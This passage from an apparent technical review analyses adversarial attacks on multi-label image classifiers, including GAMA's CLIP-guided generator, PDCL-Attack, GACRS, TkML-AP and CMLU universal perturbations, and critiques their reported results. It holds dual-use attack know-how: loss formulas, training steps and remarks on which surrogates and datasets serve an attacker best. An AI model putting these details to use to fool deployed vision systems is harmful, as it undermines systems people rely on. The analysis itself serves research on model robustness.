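| cos(h, h′) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| cos(h′, t) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| cos(h′, v) | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| L_surr | 0.950 | 0.300 |
| L_img | −0.0038 | −0.0041 |
| L_txt | 0.0052 | 0.0031 |
| Sum | 0.951 | 0.299 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from L_surr, because the formulas divide only the other two losses by 512. If GAMA's code follows the printed formulas, CLIP has very little influence on the generator. Without the division, the two CLIP losses would fall by 1.2 in this example, almost twice as much as L_surr, and would dominate training. Aich and colleagues report no experiment that varies the weights.

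### Results on the training datasets

Aich and colleagues trained generators against three surrogate models (VGG19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) with a perturbation budget of 10. They tested each generator on six victim models, including its surrogate. For Pascal VOC, they trained on the 2007 and 2012 training and validation images and tested on the 2007 test set. They also retrained four older attacks in the same setting. The table gives the mean Hamming score over the six victims.

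| Dataset | Surrogate | GAP | CDA | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (82.69 without attack) | VGG19 | 53.45 | 51.12 | 51.84 | 48.99 | 32.73 |
| VOC | ResNet-152 | 65.95 | 52.81 | 59.56 | 54.35 | 37.49 |
| VOC | DenseNet-169 | 68.64 | 61.64 | 58.97 | 55.77 | 49.19 |
| MS-COCO (66.64 without attack) | VGG19 | 30.92 | 28.34 | 17.68 | 21.48 | 18.54 |
| MS-COCO | ResNet-152 | 49.94 | 41.68 | 28.74 | 27.46 | 27.42 |
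| MS-COCO | DenseNet-169 | 33.43 | 44.29 | 26.72 | 28.82 | 14.26 |

On Pascal VOC, GAMA is clearly the strongest attack with every surrogate. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the results behind the mean vary widely between victims. GAMA lowers VGG16 and VGG19 to about 6%, but the four ResNet and DenseNet victims only to an average of 46.1%. That is still a strong result, since those four average 66.9% under BIA and 82.6% without an attack.

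TAP and BIA are better baselines here than GAP. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, GAP lowers that model's own score only from 83.12% to 72.26%, although Nakka and Salzmann's GAP generator fooled its single-label surrogate almost every time. The retrained GAP generator apparently learned little about its surrogate.

GAMA's results on MS-COCO are mixed. TAP beats it with VGG19, BIA ties it with ResNet-152, and GAMA wins by a wide margin only with DenseNet-169. Aich and colleagues report an "average absolute difference" of about 4.46 points between GAMA and the closest method, but that figure requires counting TAP's 0.86-point lead in GAMA's favour. Subtracting TAP's lead instead gives GAMA an average advantage of 3.9 points.

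Differences of less than a point may be due to chance. *Supplementary material for "GAMA"* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) reports five training runs on VOC with VGG19, each with a different random seed. The mean over the six victim models ranged from 31.1% to 33.9%. Variation of that size wouldn't erase GAMA's lead on VOC, but it could easily reverse the order of GAMA and TAP on MS-COCO with VGG19.

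### Other datasets, tasks and surrogates

The next table covers victims that differ from the surrogate in dataset or task. Each cell gives the result for the best of the four older attacks, then the result for GAMA. The detector rows give mean average precision (%) on MS-COCO, averaged over four detectors. The "small and specialised" victims are classifiers for small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), birds, cars and aircraft.

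| Training data | Victims | No attack | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | MS-COCO classifiers | 66.64 | TAP 32.57, GAMA 16.35 | BIA 35.59, GAMA 27.89 | BIA 36.13, GAMA 30.49 |
| VOC | ImageNet classifiers | 73.83 | BIA 35.75, GAMA 19.61 | BIA 36.40, GAMA 22.44 | BIA 36.68, GAMA 26.12 |
| VOC | Small and specialised | 89.60 | CDA 66.02, GAMA 56.56 | CDA 69.46, GAMA 61.26 | BIA 64.56, GAMA 59.63 |
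| VOC | Object detectors | 59.4 | CDA 24.4, GAMA 17.0 | BIA 26.4, GAMA 12.1 | – |
| MS-COCO | VOC classifiers | 82.69 | TAP 33.93, GAMA 36.17 | GAP 41.34, GAMA 39.30 | TAP 48.05, GAMA 23.25 |
| MS-COCO | ImageNet classifiers | 73.83 | TAP 17.10, GAMA 19.83 | TAP 24.45, GAMA 23.19 | TAP 29.52, GAMA 12.04 |
| MS-COCO | Object detectors | 59.4 | TAP 11.3, GAMA 18.7 | BIA 12.9, GAMA 11.7 | TAP 15.2, GAMA 5.6 |

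After training on VOC, GAMA has the best average in every test. After training on MS-COCO with VGG19, it loses to TAP on every kind of victim, including the ImageNet classifiers, although Aich and colleagues write that they beat the closest baseline "in all cases" there. But with DenseNet-169, GAMA's lead grows to between 10 and 25 points. GAMA also loses some individual comparisons despite having the better average. Against one of the aircraft classifiers, TAP with DenseNet-169 reduces accuracy to 34.0%, while GAMA reduces it to 48.5%.

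Both TAP and BIA do much worse against ImageNet classifiers here than when trained on ImageNet. Aich and colleagues suspect that the best layer depends on the dataset, so the layers that suited ImageNet surrogates may not suit VOC ones. They didn't search for better layers, so some of GAMA's lead could come from a poor choice of layers for TAP and BIA. The smaller training set may also have hurt both methods.

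GAMA's results also depend heavily on the training data and the surrogate. With VGG19 as the surrogate, GAMA lowers the MS-COCO classifiers to 16.35% after training on VOC, slightly better than the 18.54% it reaches after training on MS-COCO itself. With DenseNet-169, it lowers the VOC classifiers to 23.25% after training on MS-COCO, but only to 49.19% after training on VOC. An attacker who can choose both the data and the surrogate would therefore gain more from trying several combinations than from switching between GAMA and TAP.

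Using all the surrogates at once doesn't solve this problem. When Aich and colleagues trained one generator against all three, the victims scored 43.55% on VOC and 23.32% on MS-COCO, compared with averages of 39.8% and 20.1% for the single-surrogate generators. An attacker who picked one surrogate at random would therefore do better on average. Aich and colleagues suggest that middle-layer features from different networks may not complement each other. Mopuri and colleagues had found that using several networks improved universal perturbations, but their loss used class probabilities, and the best choice may differ for feature losses. The generator may also have needed longer training to handle three networks.

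### Whether the text matters

GAMA's losses cast doubt on Aich and colleagues' explanation that CLIP helps because its vectors carry general knowledge of pictures and language. The losses subtract CLIP's vectors from the surrogate's features number by number, although the two networks were trained separately and GAMA has no trained layer that translates one's output into the other's. Even if the 37th channel of VGG19 responds to stripes, for example, the 37th number in a CLIP vector has no reason to have anything to do with stripes.

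The numbers in a CLIP vector don't correspond to the surrogate's channels, so moving the features towards the vector for "cat and sofa" moves them in an arbitrary direction that depends on the chosen text, not towards the surrogate's features for a picture of a cat on a sofa. If the 512 numbers in every CLIP vector were shuffled in the same way, all the cosines between pictures and texts would stay the same, so the algorithm would choose the same texts. The vectors would match the surrogate's channels no better or worse than before.

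An arbitrary direction may still be useful. L_surr rewards any change that turns the features away from the clean ones, and a generator might learn only a few easy changes, as *NAT* found that TAP's generators do. A target that varies with the picture and the text could force the generator to disturb more channels. If this is why GAMA works, random vectors should do nearly as well as real texts. Giving each text a fixed random vector and leaving everything else unchanged would test this, but Aich and colleagues report no such control.

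Even with the loss ablation, it is hard to tell how much of GAMA's lead over BIA comes from CLIP. The ablation compares generators trained with ResNet-152 as the surrogate on L_img alone, on L_img and L_txt, and on all three losses. Each added loss made the attack stronger on VGG16 and ResNet-50. The ablation doesn't include the same generator trained on L_surr alone at the same layer. BIA uses that loss, but at a layer chosen by other researchers, and GAMA's generator has different activation functions from the standard one.

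L_img measures the distance between two unrelated vectors, so it doesn't measure how far the features have moved from where they began. A generator can still learn a usable attack from it, which suggests that pushing the features in an arbitrary direction can be quite effective.

The most revealing evidence comes from a test of five CLIP encoders. The table gives the victim models' mean scores after attacks by generators trained on VOC, and includes BIA with a VGG19 surrogate for comparison.

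| Encoder | VOC classifiers | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 33.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 48.9 | 32.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 50.1 | 34.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.9 | 25.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (used in GAMA) | 32.7 | 19.6 |
| BIA, without CLIP | 49.0 | 35.8 |

Aich and colleagues describe the surrogate in this test as ResNet-152, but the test may mix two surrogates, ResNet-152 and VGG19. For each victim, the ViT-B/16 results almost exactly match their VGG19 results, not their ResNet-152 results. The results for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/32 also look like those of a VGG19 surrogate, since the attack leaves the two VGG victims at 9% to 22% and all the others above 60%. The ViT-L/14 results look more like those of a ResNet-152 surrogate.

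If the ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/32 rows do come from VGG19, then on the VOC classifiers GAMA does no better with those encoders than BIA does without CLIP, and on ImageNet it does only one to three points better. GAMA's lead would then depend almost entirely on ViT-B/16. ViT-B/32 also matches images with texts and outputs 512 numbers, and differs mainly in dividing the image into larger squares. If the meaning of the texts were important, ViT-B/32 should provide much of the same benefit, but its average is 17 points worse, far more than the variation between random seeds.

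Aich and colleagues conclude from this test that transformer encoders, whose names begin with "ViT", work better than convolutional ones. Yet ViT-B/32 has the weakest results of the five encoders. The researchers may have tuned the rest of the method for ViT-B/16, or trained the other generators less. An attacker who swaps in another encoder therefore can't count on getting GAMA's published scores.

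### Comparing CLIP's vectors with each other

A later attack on single-label classifiers avoids the mismatch between the two networks. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe PDCL-Attack, which keeps BIA's loss on the surrogate and runs the perturbed picture through CLIP as well. If v′ is CLIP's vector for the perturbed picture, y the vector for a text that names its true class and t the vector for a badly fitting text, the loss from CLIP is

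L_PDCL = ‖v′ − t‖² + max(0, α − ‖v′ − y‖)²

All three vectors come from CLIP, so the distances between them are meaningful. Lowering this loss does move the picture's embedding closer to that of the wrong text and further from that of the right one. Unlike in GAMA, the gradient passes through CLIP's image encoder on its way to the generator, so each training step takes more computation. The attacker also needs the true class of every training picture.

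With this loss and ordinary texts, Yang and colleagues improved on GAMA by 1.87 percentage points. The gain rose to 4.65 points when they replaced the fixed opening words of the text with vectors they had already trained to help CLIP recognise ImageNet classes. The corrected comparison therefore helped less than the better texts, which suggests that GAMA's mismatch was not a serious handicap. This evidence is limited, however, because Yang and colleagues changed several things at once, including the use of true classes, and trained their generators on ImageNet, where one text usually describes the whole picture.

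For a multi-label version, y could be the vector of a text that names all the labels in the picture. An attacker could also try to write one text for the labels to keep and another for the labels to remove, which GAMA's comparison between unrelated vectors could not support. This would still control only how CLIP encodes the picture, and the victim model's labels might change differently.

### Concentrating the changes with a saliency map

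GAMA's perturbations cover the whole picture and can be visible. Soor, Pramanick and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Adversarial Approach to Adversarial Attacks*, try to make them less noticeable by combining GAMA's text loss with the generator from an earlier attack, the symmetric saliency-based auto-encoder (SSAE). That generator has one encoder and two decoders, one for the perturbation and one for a saliency map M, which weights each pixel by how much it should matter to the attack. The map presumably multiplies the perturbation, so that most of the change falls on a few regions.

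The training loss has four parts:

L = 0.00001 · ‖M‖ + 0.001 · | ‖h‖ − ‖h′‖ | + ‖ĥ′ − t‖ + max(0, 0.5 − ‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖)

The hats mark features scaled to length 1. The last two terms are close to L_txt in GAMA, but with a margin of 0.5, which the perturbed features reach after turning only 29 degrees from the clean ones. The loss omits L_surr and L_img. Without L_surr, only the pull towards the text can move the perturbed features past that margin, so the CLIP vector has much more influence here than in GAMA.

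The term with M is meant to keep the map small. For a 224 by 224 pixel image it cannot exceed about 0.002, while the term that pulls towards the text starts at around 1.4, the distance between two unrelated vectors of length 1. Soor and colleagues also rescale the map to the range 0 to 1 before they measure it, so the penalty can favour a map with fewer bright regions but does not weaken the perturbation overall.

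The second term compares the lengths of two feature vectors, although the paper describes it as a limit on differences between pixels. Two pictures could look completely different and still have features of equal length, so this term gives little protection against visible changes.

The table compares mean Hamming scores on VOC over the same six victims as before.

| Surrogate | BIA | GAMA | Soor and colleagues |
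|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 48.99 | 32.73 | 35.98 |
| ResNet-152 | 54.35 | 37.49 | 32.49 |
| DenseNet-169 | 55.77 | 49.19 | 54.73 |

Soor and colleagues write that their method is better "in almost all cases", which is not true of the comparison with GAMA. Of the 18 combinations of surrogate and victim, theirs has the lower score in six, four of them with ResNet-152. Even this may be too favourable. Their results for the older attacks and GAMA are almost identical to those in the GAMA paper, where the budget was 10 levels, but they limit their own perturbations to 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 51 levels. (Another passage gives the limit as 0.1. If it applied to normalised pictures, 0.2 would be only 11 or 12 levels, and the comparison would be roughly fair.)

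They measure how visible the changes are with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. They report it only for two single-label datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). In these tests, the surrogate and victim were the same model. Each cell below gives the classifier's accuracy after the attack, then the SSIM.

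| Classifier and dataset | GAMA | SSAE | Soor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 48.4%, 0.74 | 7.1%, 0.97 | 34.3%, 0.92 |
| DenseNet-121, Imagenette | 42.1%, 0.71 | 14.8%, 0.97 | 35.5%, 0.96 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 54.5%, 0.73 | 8.2%, 0.96 | 40.2%, 0.91 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 48.8%, 0.70 | 11.1%, 0.95 | 48.3%, 0.93 |

The new method's perturbations are less visible than GAMA's and at least as strong. But SSAE, which uses no text, beats it on both measures in all four tests. The improvement over GAMA evidently comes from SSAE's generator, and adding the text loss weakens the attack, at least when the attacker knows the victim classifier. Text guidance might still help a perturbation transfer to other classifiers. Soor and colleagues could have tested this in their VOC experiments, but they left SSAE out. They write that their perturbed VOC pictures also resemble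 the originals more closely than GAMA's do, but they give no SSIM values.

They also tried four wordings for the text, with VGG19 as the surrogate and VGG16 as the victim. The scores ranged from 5.85% for "a photo of a" followed by the two labels to 6.35% for the two labels alone. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the scores would also be similar if any vector of the right size worked equally well. A test with unrelated sentences could have distinguished between these explanations.

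### Texts with more than two objects

Aich and colleagues acknowledge two limits in GAMA. The surrogate layer must have as many outputs as CLIP's vectors have dimensions, and each text names exactly two classes. Soor and colleagues average the surrogate's features over all positions in the image to get a single vector, but they still need a layer with 512 channels, and their texts still name two labels.

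GAMA's texts each name two classes, but many MS-COCO pictures contain more than two and most VOC pictures contain only one. Aich and colleagues considered texts with three classes but decided that the co-occurrence table, with 8,000 entries for VOC and 512,000 for MS-COCO, would be too tedious to compute. An attacker could avoid the table by listing the combinations of labels that actually occur in the training pictures, which would also allow texts with four or more objects.

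*Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026), from researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, introduces GACRS to address this limit. It also criticises GAMA's random sampling of texts. GAMA's co-occurrence matrix records only whether two classes ever appear together, so a pair that occurs in one picture is as likely to be sampled as a pair that occurs in thousands. With only 16 draws, the sample can also consist largely of similar texts, such as several about vehicles, in which case the "least similar" one may not differ much from the picture.

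GACRS uses texts that name several objects and samples them using clustering, which groups similar items. Sampling from different groups makes it less likely that one kind of scene fills the sample. For a street picture with a person, a bicycle and a car, the candidates could then include one text about a full dinner table and another about a room with a sofa, a cat and a television.

GACRS also uses curriculum learning, selecting different pictures in different phases of training so that the generator progresses from simpler tasks to more complex ones, whereas GAMA shows the generator crowded and simple scenes in random order from the start. The researchers describe GACRS as the first generative attack to use curriculum learning and report that it consistently outperforms comparable attacks within one dataset, across datasets and across tasks.

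The two changes are independent. The curriculum needs no text, so an attacker could add it to TAP or BIA, and it might help for reasons unrelated to CLIP. The new sampling method still relies on the assumption that a better-chosen text gives the generator better guidance. If GACRS, like GAMA, compares CLIP's vectors with the features of an unrelated surrogate, more varied texts might help only because they supply more varied directions. Replacing the clustered texts with equally varied random vectors would test this.

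## One perturbation for every image: universal attacks on several labels, 2021 to 2025

LPD-Attack and GAMA compute a new perturbation for each picture but give the attacker no control over which labels change. The per-image attacks give that control but require a separate optimisation for each picture. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to any picture. An attacker who also wants to choose the labels needs a different pattern for each choice, and the number of choices grows very quickly with the number of labels.

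### Pushing the true labels out of the top k

Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, attack classifiers that report the k highest-scoring labels. Their method trains no generator. In its per-image form, it tries to push every true label out of the top k with the smallest possible perturbation. Let s_j be the score of label j, Y the set of true labels and s_[k+1] the score in position k + 1. The attack has reached its goal when this loss is zero:

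L = max( 0, max_{y∈Y} s_y − s_[k+1] )

The gradient of this loss reaches only two labels at a time, so Hu and colleagues replace the single gap with an average. Take the person with a bicycle again, with scores of 0.95 and 0.88 for the true labels, 0.27 for "car" and 0.12 for "dog", and let k be 2. The original loss is 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68. The new one averages the gaps to "car" and "dog", which gives 0.755, and so pushes both false labels up. Both have to rise if they are to fill the top two. (With 80 labels and k = 3 the average covers 77 labels, although three false ones would be enough.)

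On MS-COCO, this attack succeeded on all 1,000 test images for the top three labels. kFool, a single-label method that Hu and colleagues adapted, succeeded on 61.4% with perturbations about 11 times as large. But the attack's perturbations succeeded on only 26.5% of images when the classifier reported five labels instead of three, and on 3.9% when it reported ten. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds for the top three, so the true labels often rank just below them.

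The loss for a targeted attack is the sum of the k highest scores minus the sum of the scores of the k target labels. It is zero exactly when the target labels fill the top k. With the ten least likely labels as targets, the attack succeeded on 73.1% of MS-COCO images, compared with 59% for an adapted version of Song and colleagues' Rank I.

The universal version minimises the average untargeted loss over a training set. The algorithm goes through the training pictures one by one. If the current pattern fails on a picture, the algorithm runs the per-image attack on that picture, adds the result to the pattern and cuts the total back to a size limit. It stops once the pattern succeeds on 70% of the training pictures. Hu and colleagues used 3,000 pictures from MS-COCO for training and another 1,000 for testing. kUAPs is a universal attack built on kFool.

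| Attack | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kUAPs | 63.9% | 74.6% | 73.2% | 0.51 |
| TkML-AP, universal | 86.5% | 82.0% | 80.5% | 0.13 to 0.16 |

The limit on perturbation size lowered kUAPs' success rate. With a much looser limit, the method succeeded on 97.6% of images for the top label, but its perturbation was almost ten times as large as TkML-AP's.

The success rate also uses a looser criterion than the loss. An attack succeeds if the top k neither includes all the true labels nor consists entirely of true labels. If the top three for the person with a bicycle become "person", "car" and "dog", the attack succeeds even though "person" remains. MS-COCO pictures average more than three labels, so a universal pattern usually needs to get only one false label into the top three. Most Pascal VOC pictures have just one label, which the pattern has to push out of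 the top three, and the universal attack succeeded 65% of the time on that dataset. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to MS-COCO's 80 possible labels, which offer more false ones to promote than Pascal VOC's 20, but the success criterion could explain it just as well.

Their results also allow a rare comparison of universal and per-image attacks on the same multi-label classifier. For the top three labels on MS-COCO, the per-image attack succeeded on 100% of images with an average perturbation size of 0.0049, while the universal attack succeeded on 80.5% with a size of 0.16. If the units printed in both tables are correct, the universal perturbation is about 33 times as large.

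### Counting the target sets

TkML-AP's universal perturbation removes whatever labels it can. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) had already made universal perturbations more selective for single-label classifiers. Its perturbation fools the classifier on images from a chosen group of classes and has limited influence on the rest. A multi-label image can have both a label to remove and a label to keep, so the perturbation has to be selective within one image.

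Mahmood and Elhamifar take up this harder problem. The attacker names a target set Ω and wants one pattern that removes those labels from any picture that contains them. With C labels there are 2^C possible sets. For sets of exactly five among 25 labels, the count is

(25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 53,130

The top line counts ordered choices, and the bottom line counts the orders in which the same five labels can come. Mahmood and Elhamifar's images have 602,112 values each, so at one byte per value, storing one pattern for each of the 53,130 sets would take about 32 gigabytes, which is manageable. Training time is the problem, because patterns for 40 such sets took them about 18 hours per training pass on one graphics card, or 27 minutes per set. At that rate, all 53,130 sets would take 2.7 years per pass, and all 33.5 million sets of any size would take about 1,700 years.

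An attacker who has one set in mind doesn't face this problem and can optimise the pattern directly. Mahmood and Elhamifar call this method the oracle and use it as the standard for everything else. It maximises

Σ_{k∈Ω} H_k(u) − γ Σ_{q∉Ω} R_q(u)

H_k is the average binary cross-entropy of target label k on the perturbed pictures, and γ sets the weight of the penalty R_q for disturbing another label q:

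R_q(u) = average of max( 0, −tanh(z_q · z′_q) )

Here z_q and z′_q are the label's logits before and after the attack. The penalty is zero as long as both have the same sign. If the logit for "bicycle" falls from 2 to 0.4, the penalty is zero, and if it falls to −0.4, the penalty is tanh(0.8), or 0.66. This avoids some of the gradient conflict that arises in per-image attacks when a holding loss keeps raising the logit of a label that was never at risk of changing sign. But if a logit has gone from 3 to −2, the tanh is so flat that the penalty provides almost no gradient to bring it back.

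### A generator that takes a list of labels

One way to handle the large number of possible target sets is to train a single generator that takes the target set as input. Mahmood and Elhamifar adapted NAG, which turns random noise into universal perturbations, by conditioning it on a label vector. During training, the generator produces perturbations for one label at a time. At test time, it receives a combined vector for all the labels in the target set Ω and returns one perturbation.

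This generator is trained only on single labels, so it has to extrapolate from "person" alone and "bicycle" alone to both together. An attacker could equally well train it on random sets of labels, which would be a fairer test of what a generator can do, but the paper does not report such a test.

### Learning patterns that can be added

Their own method, CMLU (compositional multi-label universal attack), has no generator network. It learns one pattern u_i for each label and builds every other pattern by addition:

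u_Ω = Σ_{i∈Ω} u_i

The attacker clips the sum to the budget ε before using it. With 100 labels, the attacker must learn and store 100 patterns, and an attack on 20 labels takes 20 additions. The method assumes that the effect on each label comes from that label's own pattern, so the formal problem requires the patterns to be mutually orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero).

The patterns have to learn to work in company. The faster of two versions, CMLU-β, does this by adding random mixtures of the other patterns during training. With the four labels of the earlier example, one step for "person" might go as follows:

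1. Take training pictures that contain a person.
2. Draw a random number of other labels, say two, and random weights between 0 and 1 for them, say 0.7 for "bicycle" and 0.2 for "dog".
3. Form the mixture u_person + 0.7 u_bicycle + 0.2 u_dog, clip it to the budget and add it to the pictures.
4. Compute the loss on "person", which should go up, and the penalty R for "car", the only label that isn't in the mixture.
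5. Update u_person and leave the other patterns as they are.

The algorithm repeats this for every label in every batch. The repetition trains the pattern for "person" to remove that label whichever other patterns are present, without affecting labels that are not under attack. In principle the sum still covers all 2^C sets, but training samples from them instead of going through every one, so the computation per pass grows only in proportion to the number of labels.

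If the algorithm draws the number of other labels uniformly, a mixture over 100 labels contains about 50 of them on average. The patterns would then train mostly on larger sets than those in the tests, which contain at most 20 labels. This may be why CMLU-β performs so well in those tests.

CMLU-α searches for the worst mixture instead of using a random one. Before each update, it adjusts the weights for ten steps to make the attack on label k fail. This takes almost three times as long (137 hours per pass on OpenImages, compared with 48) and works much less well, perhaps because no pattern could overcome some of these mixtures and training on them would waste updates.

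### Why separately trained patterns don't add up

A simpler idea is to train a pattern for each label by direct optimisation and add the patterns together. Suppose two patterns use the full budget ε at every pixel value, and their first four values are (+ε, +ε, −ε, −ε) and (+ε, −ε, −ε, +ε). Their sum after clipping is (+ε, 0, −ε, 0). They cancel at half of these values, so each pattern keeps half of its strength.

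The loss grows with the number of patterns. If their signs are unrelated, clipping the sum amounts to a majority vote at each pixel value. With five patterns, each keeps 37.5% of its push on its own label, and with 20 only about 18%. On NUS-WIDE, a directly optimised pattern for one label still succeeded on 63.5% of pictures with a fifth of the usual budget, and on 94.9% with three fifths, so dilution alone shouldn't make an attack on two labels fail. Yet on OpenImages, the sum of two separately trained patterns removed both labels from only 29.6% of pictures. Unless OpenImages is far more sensitive to the budget, each pattern must also be interfering with the removal of the other's target label.

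Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute the failure to texture. The separately trained patterns look very different from one another, and the features that matter for each label fade when the patterns are combined. They also mapped the classifier's average confidence over weighted mixtures of two patterns, for all pairs of labels. Separately trained patterns had hardly any region where both labels disappeared, while CMLU-β had a clear one.

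According to the CMLU paper, its patterns vary only subtly from label to label, so a sum preserves what they share. This fits poorly with the orthogonality assumption, because two patterns with a large part in common are not orthogonal. The printed training algorithm has no step that makes them so. The paper reports dot products between CMLU's patterns and the oracle's, but not between CMLU's patterns for different labels, which would show how independent the labels are.

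### The test on OpenImages

The largest experiment uses 100 labels from OpenImages and a classifier called ASL, named after the asymmetric loss used to handle the many labels absent from each image. The attacker knows the classifier, and the perturbation budget is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds only if it removes every target label. The weighted sum uses coefficients fitted separately to each target set. SGA, a newer method for universal perturbations, here trains one pattern per label.

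| Method | 1 target | 2 targets | 5 targets | 10 targets | 20 targets | Non-target flips, 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 1.47% |
| Simple sum | 97.6% | 29.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Weighted sum | 97.6% | 49.4% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| SGA, then sum | 98.9% | 41.4% | 0.9% | 0.15% | 0% | – |
| NAG, conditioned on labels | 95.9% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 79.9% | 84.2% | 1.84% |
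| CMLU-α | 92.2% | 66.7% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 32.3% | 0.77% |
| CMLU-β | 97.3% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 1.67% |

CMLU-β stays within about two points of direct optimisation at every size, which is impressive given that the attacker only has to add patterns together. The weighted sum fails even with coefficients fitted to the target set, which suggests that no combination of separately trained patterns removes ten labels, though the fitting may have missed one.

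Direct optimisation isn't an upper bound on performance, since SGA beats it for one target. It also doesn't always take longer than CMLU. On OpenImages, one pass of direct optimisation took 47 hours for 100 target sets, about as long as a pass of CMLU-β. An attacker with fewer than 100 sets in mind could optimise each one directly and get slightly better patterns. CMLU is more useful to an attacker who wants to choose the targets later.

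### Does the generator attack labels or whole groups?

NAG never saw a set of 20 labels in training, but on OpenImages it still removed all 20 from 84.2% of pictures. Judged by fooling rate, this clearly contradicts Mahmood and Elhamifar's claim in their introduction that generative approaches "would be ineffective for unseen label combinations". They respond that NAG also changes many other labels, and so must have learned to disturb large groups of labels together instead of finding a direction for each.

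That may be right, but the numbers support it only weakly. With 20 targets among 100 labels, 80 labels should stay as they are. NAG flipped about 1.5 of those 80 per image, CMLU-β 1.3 and direct optimisation 1.2. The difference between 1.5 and 1.3 is hardly enough to show that NAG attacks groups of labels and CMLU-β doesn't.

The flip rate is also a poor test of this question. Every test picture must contain all the target labels, so in a 20-label test the classifier must have found at least 20 labels in it. Suppose it found 22. A pattern that erased every label would flip only two of the 80 non-target labels, or 2.5%, and would look quite selective. The other 78 were already absent, so the pattern couldn't remove them.

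The MS-COCO results, for which Mahmood and Elhamifar used 40 labels, make the same worry more concrete. With a single target and ASL as the classifier, direct optimisation flipped 6.5% of the other 39 labels, or about 2.5 per picture. CMLU-β flipped 3.5 per picture and NAG 3.9. An average MS-COCO picture has fewer than three labels besides the target. Some of the flips may be false additions, and pictures with a given label may have more labels than average, but these counts are large enough that the attacks could be removing most of the labels present. A separate flip rate for the labels present would settle the matter, as would a baseline that tries to erase every label.

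CMLU could depend on a component that its patterns share. If the patterns have much in common, adding 20 of them together strengthens the common part, which probably harms many labels because every pattern contains it. That would also explain why CMLU's fooling rate barely changes between one target and 20 targets.

### Smaller datasets and a second classifier

NAG did worse on NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO, where the target sets had one to five labels. Its fooling rate was close to CMLU-α's and fell as the sets grew, while CMLU-β stayed closest to direct optimisation. The next table gives the non-target flip rates for ASL and ML-Decoder, a classifier that uses attention to detect each label in the image.

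| Classifier and dataset | Targets | Direct optimisation | NAG | CMLU-β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 1 | 6.17% | 8.32% | 7.96% |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 5 | 8.10% | 1.32% | 7.93% |
| ASL, MS-COCO | 1 | 6.50% | 10.1% | 8.90% |
| ASL, MS-COCO | 5 | 8.66% | 7.21% | 9.59% |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | 1 | 2.86% | 3.96% | 4.23% |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | 5 | 3.01% | 2.55% | 3.02% |
| ML-Decoder, MS-COCO | 1 | 7.38% | 11.8% | 9.65% |
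| ML-Decoder, MS-COCO | 5 | 9.81% | 13.7% | 10.5% |

Mahmood and Elhamifar say that NAG's flip rate is significantly higher than those of the oracle and CMLU-β, but it is higher than CMLU-β's in only six of their 12 comparisons, counting those with sets of three labels. But NAG's low rates aren't evidence in its favor either. The 1.32% on NUS-WIDE comes from a setting in which NAG's success had declined, so it may be based on a few easy images.

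CMLU-β needs a large perturbation budget. For one target on NUS-WIDE, cutting the budget from 0.05 to 0.03 lowered its fooling rate from 97.6% to 84.2%, while the rate for direct optimisation fell from 98.9% to 94.9%. The usual generator limit of 10 levels lies between those two budgets. At the full budget, even single-label patterns leave a structural similarity of only about 0.67. GAMA's was higher in tests by Soor and colleagues, although those tests used different images.

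Protecting the other labels also lowers CMLU-β's fooling rate more than that of direct optimisation. When Mahmood and Elhamifar doubled the weight on the penalty from 15 to 30, CMLU-β's flip rate fell from 8.3% to 6.6% and its fooling rate from 98.5% to 85.5%. Direct optimisation's fooling rate fell by six points for a similar improvement in flip rate. They acknowledge that treating labels as independent is a limitation, and give the example of "cat" and "animal", where a pattern cannot easily remove one label and keep the other.

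### Uneven transfer

The following fooling rates are for patterns trained against one of the two classifiers and used on the other.

| Surrogate → victim, dataset | Method | 1 target | 3 targets | 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL → ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | Direct optimisation | 90.1% | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| ASL → ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | CMLU-β | 89.9% | 78.4% | 75.4% |
| ML-Decoder → ASL, NUS-WIDE | Direct optimisation | 24.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
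| ML-Decoder → ASL, NUS-WIDE | CMLU-β | 33.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| ASL → ML-Decoder, MS-COCO | Direct optimisation | 34.6% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| ASL → ML-Decoder, MS-COCO | CMLU-β | 42.9% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| ML-Decoder → ASL, MS-COCO | Direct optimisation | 64.4% | 28.3% | 19.6% |
| ML-Decoder → ASL, MS-COCO | CMLU-β | 64.8% | 34.5% | 21.2% |

ASL is a much better surrogate on NUS-WIDE, and ML-Decoder is much better on MS-COCO. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can't tell which to use, and with the wrong choice on NUS-WIDE, a five-label attack never succeeds. Mahmood and Elhamifar conclude that the vulnerable regions for different labels are often common across models, which holds for about half of the results in the table.

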